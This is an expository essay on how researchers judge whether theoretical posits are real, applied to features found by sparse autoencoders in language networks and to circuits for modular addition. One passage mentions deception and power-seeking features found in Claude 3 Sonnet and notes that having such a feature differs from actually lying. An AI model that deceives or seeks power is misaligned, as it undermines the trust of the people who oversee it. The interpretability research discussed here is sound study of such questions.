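# Whether a theoretical object is real: how researchers justify claims about what their models and concepts describe

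## What is being asked when someone asks whether a posit is real

A posit is an object, property or variable in a scientific theory that nobody observes directly. Examples are electrons in physics, general intelligence in psychology, and "features" in the study of neural networks. People who work with a posit eventually ask whether it exists, is only a convenient way of talking, or is a by-product of the method used to find it.

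The electron, a particle with a fixed mass and a negative charge, is the textbook case of a posit. Physicists infer it from its effects, such as the white streak it leaves in a cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour. A much newer posit comes from research on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language network (a program that takes in text and produces text by arithmetic on long lists of numbers) released in March 2024. Its developer, Anthropic, described a combination of neurons, the network's elementary computing units, that becomes active when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or shows a picture of it. The researchers labelled this combination "Golden Gate Bridge", inferring the concept from numbers they can print out.

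Scientists posit unobserved things because observations alone don't show how they are connected. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant. Particles do not appear in that law. But if a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics and bounce off the walls of the container, the law follows by calculation, and the same particles also account for what temperature is. Researchers who study the insides of networks have a similar motive. The full list of a network's internal numbers determines its output exactly, but a person reading it would understand almost nothing. The shorter description "the bridge direction is active" lets that person guess what comes next.

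### Realism, instrumentalism and constructive empiricism

A realist about a posit thinks the evidence warrants believing that it exists, independently of the theory and method that describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Realism* divides the general position into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world science investigates does not depend on minds. The semantic commitment is that sentences about electrons mean what they appear to mean, and are true or false accordingly. The epistemological commitment is that our best theories give us knowledge of such things, or at least something close to the truth about them.

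An instrumentalist regards the posit as a tool for prediction or control, useful whether or not it exists. This attitude is as old as modern science. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts, Cardinal Bellarmine took Copernicus's sun-centred system as a useful instrument that fitted the appearances, while Galileo held that the planets really do orbit the sun. In the first half of the twentieth century, the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers associated with Vienna, turned the attitude into a theory of meaning. On their view, "electron" gets its meaning from observable things, and might simply mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. This is hard to sustain because physicists also use "electron" for what flows in a wire, where there is no streak.

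Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), drops the theory of meaning but keeps the caution about unobservable things. Van Fraassen reads claims about electrons literally, as realists do, but disagrees with them about what someone who accepts a theory must believe. He calls a theory *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit oneself to working within it, which leaves open whether the unobservable things it describes exist. "Observable" here means observable with the unaided senses, so on this view a biologist at a microscope sees an image and not a cell. A physicist who holds this view can still design electron experiments and talk about electrons just as her colleagues do.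 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this is a thesis about what science aims at. It allows people to believe in electrons but denies that doing science requires the belief.

Van Fraassen's main argument is that believing a theory adequate risks less than believing it true. One reply is that both beliefs go beyond the evidence. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that existing data do not favour "this theory fits all observable phenomena, past and future" over "this theory fits everything observed so far". Van Fraassen grants that adequacy goes far beyond what anyone can know at a given time, but answers that taking a small risk does not oblige anyone to take a larger one. The dispute is then about how much risk a reasonable person should accept, and it may have no general solution.

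The question of whether posits are real may not need a general answer. A person can be a realist about electrons and an instrumentalist about some other posit, and Peter Achinstein has argued that a compelling case for any entity can come only from evidence about that entity. On that approach, one needs to know what a particular posit commits its users to.

### Shorthand, or a claim that something exists

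Psychologists faced this problem in the 1940s, when theories of learning were using more and more unobserved quantities, such as drive and habit strength. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that their colleagues were using one name for two different things.

An *intervening variable*, such as electrical resistance, is shorthand for relations among observed quantities. If 12 volts drive 3 amperes through a wire, its resistance is 4 ohms, and stating the resistance is the same as stating how much current a given voltage will produce. A *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, involves the claim that some unobserved thing exists or some unobserved process occurs. Statements about electrons mean more than the observations that support them, and MacCorquodale and Meehl called this excess "surplus meaning",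 a term they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

In practice, the two differ in what could make them wrong. Nobody can accept all the measurements of voltage and current and still reject resistance. But one can accept the pressure law for a gas and still reject the particles it is deduced from, because the law could hold even if gases were made of something else.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's chief example was "habit strength", from the psychologist Clark Hull. Hull wrote it as a product of four functions, which covered the number of rewards an animal had received, the size of the rewards, the delay before them, and the timing of stimulus and response. As mathematics, habit strength exists in the trivial sense that the equation fits the data. They counted 15 alternative and equivalent sets of variables that could be made by grouping the same terms differently. If Hull also means that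 habit strength is a state of the nervous system, his theory could be false even if every equation in it holds.

They therefore proposed different standards. An intervening variable only has to be convenient, but a hypothetical construct has to be true, and at a minimum it has to be compatible with what the next more basic science has established. They worried that a term could shift from one to the other without anyone saying so. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general term for basic strivings, which is harmless, and some pages later describe the libido as flowing, getting dammed up and returning to earlier channels. By then the term refers to a thing with hydraulic properties, although the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through.

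These examples make the distinction look sharper than it is. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects. The two methods give the same answer, which is an empirical fact and does not follow from any definition. So when there is more than one way to measure what a shorthand term stands for, even that term can involve a bet that the measures will agree.

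### What is inside a network

A language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. The computation uses a much larger set of numbers, the *weights*, which are fixed after training. An activation with $D$ numbers is a point in a space of $D$ dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a particular mixture of the $D$ numbers. We find how far an activation points along a direction of length one by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results.

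Many researchers take it as a working hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. A space of $D$ dimensions can hold only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition* is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

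A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or fixing its strength, to change the output. *Patching* means copying an activation from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes. A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers credit with a particular computation. Probes need only recorded activations, whereas steering and patching alter the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats probe results on their own as clues and requires a mechanistic explanation to combine observation with causal tests.

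A probe can only find what its maker went looking for. The bridge direction came out of a method that starts without labels, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, it approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i).$$

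Here $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_F$ are the dictionary directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of the $i$-th direction on this input. The SAE computes that strength from a learned list of numbers $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a learned constant $c_i$, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

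$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\Big].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

In a toy case, let each activation have two numbers, let the dictionary hold three directions of length one, $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,0.8)$, and set $\mathbf{b}=0$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose training has made each $\mathbf{e}_i$ equal to $\mathbf{d}_i$, with constants $-5$, $-5$ and $-0.5$. For the activation $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, the three sums are $3-5=-2$, $4-5=-1$ and $5-0.5=4.5$. ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, so the strengths are $0$, $0$ and $4.5$. The reconstruction is $4.5\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.7,3.6)$, the squared error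 is $0.3^2+0.4^2=0.25$, and the loss is $0.25+4.5=4.75$. A perfect reconstruction with strength $5$ would have a higher loss of $5$, which is why this kind of penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate strengths.

If we remove $\mathbf{d}_3$ from the dictionary, the best description of the same activation changes from 4.5 of the third direction to 2.5 of the first plus 3.5 of the second, with a loss of $0.5+6=6.5$. The single-direction description has a lower loss, but the loss doesn't show whether the network uses that direction.

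Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The bridge direction is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues say that the loss is a proxy for interpretable features, their actual goal, and that nobody has a ground truth to check it against.

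In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the strength of dictionary direction 31,164,353 is an intervening variable, because it is a fixed calculation on recorded numbers. It exists as surely as any sum does. "The network's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" is a hypothetical construct. Attaching that label to the direction moves a reader from the intervening variable to the hypothetical construct, and the shift is as easy to miss as the one by which libido came to be treated as a fluid.

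### Complete access and disputed units

Neural networks are an odd subject for a debate about unobservable things, because in one sense nothing in them is hidden. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers know a network's weights and architecture, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can intervene at any point to arbitrarily high precision. They compare this to a physicist who could measure and manipulate every atom at will. Only people who have the weights can do this; outsiders discussing Claude 3 Sonnet have had to guess even the length of its activations. Even with full access, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers must posit features as unseen entities, like subatomic particles, because the variables that matter to the computation are generally not the individual neurons or weights.

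Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable is of little help here, because researchers can display any number in the network. They have not agreed on which groupings of the numbers are the right units of description. This problem is closer to the one with Hull's 15 sets of variables than to the one with electrons.

Even the case against the neuron as a unit is open to argument. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and they took this to mean there was no strong match. A reader's critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion because correlations in a simulation of chance stayed below 0.02. Both can be right, since features may be far from identical to neurons and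 still be related to them.

The word "feature" has several meanings in current use. For Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a feature is a subspace, defined purely geometrically, and further evidence is needed to show whether it means anything. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), features are patterns of activation that people can interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) requires more, namely that something inside the network corresponds to an external condition and that the network uses this correspondence to carry out its task. Two researchers can therefore agree that a network "has a bridge feature" but mean very different things by it.

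### Four claims in one label

At least four separate claims can be at stake when someone says that the bridge feature is real:

1. Something stable is there.
2. It belongs to the network and not to the method that found it.
3. It is what its label says.
4. It corresponds to something outside the network.

A realist about the electron needs only the first three claims: that the streaks in cloud chambers recur, that they are not a quirk of the apparatus, and that their cause has the mass and charge the theory gives it. The fourth claim applies to posits that are supposed to carry information. An electron is not about anything, so the question of whether it matches something else does not arise.

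The bridge direction does well on stability. Essentially all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fed the network the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in each of several other languages, this direction always had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

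But a stable result can still depend on the method. A sieve with five-millimetre holes sorts gravel the same way every time, but the five-millimetre cutoff is a fact about the sieve. In the 1-million dictionary, text about the bridge activates a direction for popular tourist attractions, which also responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel; the direction for the bridge itself comes from the 34-million dictionary. A "San Francisco" direction in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues also found that a concept tends to get its own direction only if it is common enough for the size of the dictionary. For the largest, with about 12 million directions in use, the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the frequency that matters is the one in the network's training data, the threshold is a fact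 about the network; if it is the one in the SAE's training data, the threshold is a fact about the method. They could not tell which, because the two sets of text were so alike.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that only 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest dictionary had a recognisable counterpart among those listed for the largest. A reply to the critique objected that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, which weakens this evidence. Splitting also does not prove that the directions are artefacts. A large-scale map shows streets where a small-scale one shows a dot, and both can be accurate. But which direction counts as "the" bridge direction depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. What a dictionary leaves out also depends on its size. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features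 for only about 60% of them.

Steering along the direction changes what the network writes, which is evidence that the direction belongs to the network, but the label could still be wrong. Templeton and colleagues had another language network grade how well passages of text fitted each label, and the grades fell as the activations got weaker. According to the critique, the typical passage on which the bridge direction is active has nothing to do with the bridge, and the label fits only at very high activations, which make up less than a tenth of the total (a figure read off a graph by eye). Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They also list several possible explanations for the weak ones, including related ideas such as other San Francisco landmarks, interference from other directions, flaws in the SAE, and a label that is slightly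 off. Each explanation would call for a different correction, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which is right.

Finding the same direction again with a second SAE would not show that the label is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that recurrence across dictionaries does not by itself validate what a feature means. The survey also separates three things that a sentiment feature might do, each of which needs its own test: predict the sentiment of a text, let someone steer it, or play a part in how the network itself computes it.

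Finally, a label can be correct even if nothing outside the network corresponds to it. This is easy to overlook with the Golden Gate Bridge, because the bridge exists. But the label is strictly "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", and a reference can occur in a novel where the bridge has collapsed, or in a message from someone pretending to stand on it. The direction would be active and the label correct, even though the situation described isn't real. The smallest dictionary also has a feature for immaterial beings such as ghosts, souls and angels, and its description may be accurate whether or not such beings exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* raises the general question of whether language networks represent causal information about real-world entities, or only the syntax of words and which words occur together.

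This matters most when a feature's label is alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their mere existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

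## Predictive and explanatory success

Most people who believe in electrons do so because physics that uses electrons makes predictions that come true. This is an *inference to the best explanation*, in which a hypothesis earns belief by explaining something better than its rivals do. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, sets it out as an argument whose conclusion follows strictly from its premises. In paraphrase:

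1. Whatever the fact, it is reasonable to believe the best explanation anyone has offered for it.
2. F is a fact.
3. Hypothesis H explains F.
4. No rival on offer explains F as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe H.

Most critics reject the first premise. Musgrave states it as a claim about what it is reasonable to believe, because the best available explanation is sometimes false. Someone who hears scratching in the wall and keeps losing cheese can reasonably believe there is a mouse and still be wrong.

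The *no-miracles argument* applies the same pattern of reasoning to science as a whole. Its name comes from Hilary Putnam, who remarked that on any view other than realism, science could succeed only by a miracle.

1. Theory T's predictions about observable things keep coming true.
2. If T is true and the things it posits exist, this success is to be expected.
3. No other account of T's success is as good.
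4. So it is reasonable to believe T, and to believe that its posits exist.

A constructive empiricist might accept the argument but conclude only that T is empirically adequate. Musgrave objects that adequacy explains nothing here. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, while "everything observable is as if it were raining" only redescribes the wet streets. Arthur Fine, whom Norton (2026) quotes in *Small-r realism*, made the more basic objection that the argument relies on good explanations tending to be true, which anti-realists doubt. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, does not think this kind of circularity is vicious, but notes that it does little to persuade the undecided.

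### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s the planet Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier had overestimated the planet's distance from the sun, which he put at about 36 times the Earth's instead of 30, and its mass, which he put at about twice the true figure.

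In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could account for (there are 60 arcseconds in an arcminute). Later measurements raised the figure to 43. He again inferred unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, Le Verrier calculated an orbit of just under 20 days for the proposed planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades and reported several sightings, but none was confirmed. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet or any adjustable number.

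Both of Le Verrier's inferences fit Musgrave's five lines. Even the fourth premise was defensible in 1859, because the correct explanation needed a theory that nobody had until 1915. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Researchers who use inference to the best explanation can compare a hypothesis only with rivals that someone has thought of, and Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of ordinary theories that also fitted their evidence.

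### Successful theories whose posits do not exist

A realist can set Vulcan aside, since it never led to a confirmed prediction. Larry Laudan's examples, from a 1981 paper, are harder to dismiss because he chose theories that had been successful. His twelve examples, which Norton reprints, are the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, the bodily humours, electrical effluvia, a geology based on Noah's flood, phlogiston, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat, vital forces, the electromagnetic ether, the optical ether, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. Caloric, a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea in 1824 to work out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines that still stands. The optical ether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried light waves, does not exist either.

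Many philosophers draw a *pessimistic induction* from such cases, concluding that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, as past ones did. Lyons (2015), in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Science*, thinks the cases work better as counterexamples. If realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, a few successful theories that are not even approximately true refute that claim, without any prediction about current science.

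Van Fraassen replies to the no-miracles argument that a theory's success doesn't have to be explained by its truth. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the survivors are bound to be successful, much as surviving species are bound to be well adapted. This explains why the theories now in use have good records, but not why a particular theory keeps succeeding. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right, and that person still has only an even chance on the eleventh. Good theories do far better than that on new cases. Van Fraassen says the survivors describe real regularities in nature. Norton replies that this doesn't rule out deeper truths helping a theory to survive.

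Realists have tried to shorten Laudan's list by counting only *novel* success, meaning correct predictions of data that played no part in developing the theory. This removes some entries, but according to Lyons, the phlogiston, caloric and ether theories all had novel successes. In a famous example, Siméon Poisson deduced from the wave theory of light that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. He considered this result absurd, but François Arago then saw the spot.

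Another realist answer is to believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success. Physicists still accept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines but no longer believe in caloric, the fluid he took heat to be, so perhaps his success didn't depend on the fluid. Some realists keep only a theory's mathematical structure, such as the equations for light that physicists still used after they gave up the ether. Norton objects that nobody can tell which parts of a new theory are indispensable, and that in Carnot's memoir they are hard to identify even in hindsight.

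Norton also attacks the pessimistic induction directly, arguing, with credit to Stathis Psillos, that it leaves out the present evidence for present theories. A chemist has a great deal of specific evidence that burning involves oxygen, and earlier chemists' belief in phlogiston is a weak reason to discount it. Norton adds that Laudan's cases are not a fair sample. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories and 40 laws at random from an inventory and found that scientists had abandoned 15% of the theories and 12.5% of the laws. Those figures probably understate how many are false, because a theory can be false before anyone abandons it. Norton's main point still holds against the induction, but it is less effective against Lyons, whose counterexamples only have to be successful and false. Those counterexamples leave open the weaker claim that success usually indicates truth.

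### How often success indicates truth

Whether that weaker claim holds depends on how many false theories there are to begin with. Suppose that 1% of the candidate theories in some field are true, that 95% of the true ones succeed, and that 5% of the false ones succeed as well. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are true and 95 of those succeed. The other 9,900 are false, but 495 of them succeed. A successful theory is then true with probability

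$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{success})=\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 0.16.$$

Success has made the theory sixteen times as probable, but at 16% it is still probably false. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction both leave out this base rate. The result also casts doubt on Musgrave's first premise, since it is odd to call a belief reasonable when its probability is so low.

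By the same arithmetic, if half of all candidates were true, a successful one would be true 95% of the time. With the original 1%, a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises the probability from 16% to 78%, which is why Jean Perrin's several separate lines of evidence for atoms were so convincing. A single test that only 0.1% of false theories could pass would raise it from 1% to 91%, and novel predictions matter when they are tests of this kind.

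Nobody knows these percentages for science as a whole. Estimating how many false theories would pass a test requires allowing for theories no one has thought of, which is the problem Stanford raised. The estimate can be better for a single theory, because background knowledge narrows the candidates. This supports Norton's view that realists should argue case by case.

### Networks that learned to add

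Small networks trained on *modular addition* are a good test case because researchers can check an explanation against every number inside the network. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In general, $(a+b) \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on this task with $p=113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks first memorised those pairs. Much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data, they began to answer almost all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. Any correct method of addition would explain the right answers. Nanda and colleagues posited a particular one:

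1. For several whole numbers $k$, turn $a$ and $b$ into angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$, and store the sine and cosine of each.
2. Use trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$.
3. Score every candidate answer $c$ by $\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$ and choose the highest score.

On a twelve-hour clock with $k=1$, 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. With $p=113$ and $k=1$, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998, a gap too small to distinguish them reliably. The main network used five values of $k$, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

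This posit implied that the network's final weights should contain only sines and cosines at the five frequencies, and they did, with a residual of less than 0.55%. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tried *ablation*, deleting a component to see what happens. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores seriously worsened its performance, whereas removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing at random. The ablations are the strongest evidence for the posit, because a network that added in some other way should have kept working after them.

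Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found networks that had also learned the task but did not fit this account. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". The pizza algorithm also places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 10 and 5 that point lies on a line through the centre at 225°, and doubling the angle gives 450° again. The method breaks down when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because the halfway point is then the centre itself. Networks get round this by using several frequencies. The score for one frequency is

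$$\big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

so the network should be less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues produced the pizza algorithm by fixing a network's *attention*, the step that sets how much each token contributes, so that every token counted equally. With one frequency isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock would have had a false explanation that accounted for most of the variance.

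### What later work changed

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, but less exactly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the right answer. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of $p$, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

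Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks. They analysed the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points formed the filled disc expected of the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

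That conclusion is based on the shape of values in the first layer, but the two networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means that confidence depends strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail one uses to tell them apart.

The frequencies and the wave-shaped scores have survived all of this, but the account of how the network combines the two angles (step 2) has changed. The 2023 ablations had mostly tested the part that survived. It is easier to be a selective realist about a network than about caloric, because researchers can delete part of the network and check whether it still succeeds.

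*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons work together in a network of 512 neurons with $p=23$. Each neuron settles on one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels when the network adds the signals. The frequency depends on the neuron's random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the outset, and so assumes that waves are the right variables. It investigates why training should produce waves at all.

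Networks that fail at the task are a harder case. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that scored 0.40% because their training labels contained so many errors. Their weights still had much of the expected wave pattern, and idealised networks built from that pattern scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that the algorithm was already there and that grokking sharpens it. But idealising the weights could also have produced the accuracy. The pattern is real, but an explanation that predicts 95.8% for a network that scored 0.40% leaves out something important about that network.

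Other researchers have taken the idea beyond the original networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) looks for the trigonometric algorithm in networks trained by different learning rules, and compares removing the strongest frequencies with removing random ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language network, uses a single base-ten mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours of the day. Someone who knew only the clock might have expected it to add months on a circle of twelve and weekdays on a circle of seven.

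### Which virtues bear on truth

When two explanations both fit the evidence, researchers need a reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such reasons from the philosophy of science and apply them to interpretability. They use *virtue* for a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and *value* for any property researchers prize. They require a valid explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a chain of causes. To choose between valid explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

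They define most of the virtues mathematically. *Accuracy* is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was fitted to, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data that became available only later. *Co-explanation* measures how well $E$ ties separate observations together:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}.$$

If $E$ gives each of two observations a probability of 0.1 but gives the pair a probability of 0.08, the pair is 8 times as probable as it would be if the observations were independent. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.1. An explanation is *hard to vary* if any small change to it lowers its log accuracy minus its complexity. The Vulcan hypothesis was easy to vary, because when nobody could find the planet, astronomers replaced it with a swarm of smaller bodies or a cloud of dust.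 General relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit could not be adjusted in this way.

The base-rate calculation implies that each of these virtues is evidence of truth to the extent that false explanations tend to lack it. Fruitfulness is good evidence by this standard. Accuracy on the original data is weaker evidence, because a flexible enough explanation can fit almost anything. An SAE, for example, can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the network uses. Consistency is necessary for truth, but many false explanations are also consistent.

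How much a model's simplicity should count depends on the researcher's goal. Lin compares two standard scores for statistical models, AIC and BIC, both of which penalise a model for each adjustable number it contains. The penalty per number is 2 in AIC and the natural logarithm of the sample size in BIC. With 100 observations, the BIC penalty is about 4.6, so an extra number that improves the fit by 3 points is worth adding under AIC but not under BIC. Lin argues that AIC suits someone who wants the best predictions, and BIC someone who wants the true model.

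Practical usefulness is the most doubtful item. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a kind of fruitfulness, with examples such as using SAE features to remove knowledge from a network or build a classifier. But false theories can be very useful. Navigators who steer by the stars, for example, still calculate as if the sky turned around the Earth. Success at a practical task is evidence that an explanation is true only if a false one would probably have failed at it.

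## Testing a method where nothing should be found

If a method reports an object as often when it is absent as when it is present, a positive result is no evidence that the object is there. Researchers can check for this with a *null test*, in which they run the method on a system where the object is absent and see whether the method reports it anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks a theoretical object has a 10% chance of being real, and her method detects such objects 95% of the time when they are real. If the method also gives a positive result 5% of the time when the object is absent, a positive result raises the probability to 68%. If it does so 95% of the time, the probability stays at 10%.

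### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In the best-known null test, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). This kind of scan tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers tested each voxel separately, comparing its signal while the salmon was shown photographs with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

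The arithmetic explains most of this. If nothing is going on in any voxel, the expected number of false positives is

$$8{,}064\times 0.001\approx 8.$$

If the voxels were independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be $0.999^{8064}$, or about 0.0003. A typical human scan has 130,000 voxels, so the expected number of false positives is 130. The salmon had twice as many active voxels as expected, but voxels are not independent. Noise spreads across neighbouring voxels, and analysts blur the images slightly, so false positives tend to come in clumps.

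The remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. If that chance is 5%, the threshold here is about 1 in 160,000. In their full paper of the same name, Bennett, Baird and colleagues used two less severe corrections, and no active voxels remained, even when they accepted an error rate of 25%. They also found that 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not made such corrections. A human study without the correction might still have been right, but its active voxels were weak evidence. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

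### Networks that have learned nothing

In interpretability, the closest equivalent to the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction gave plausible results on such networks.

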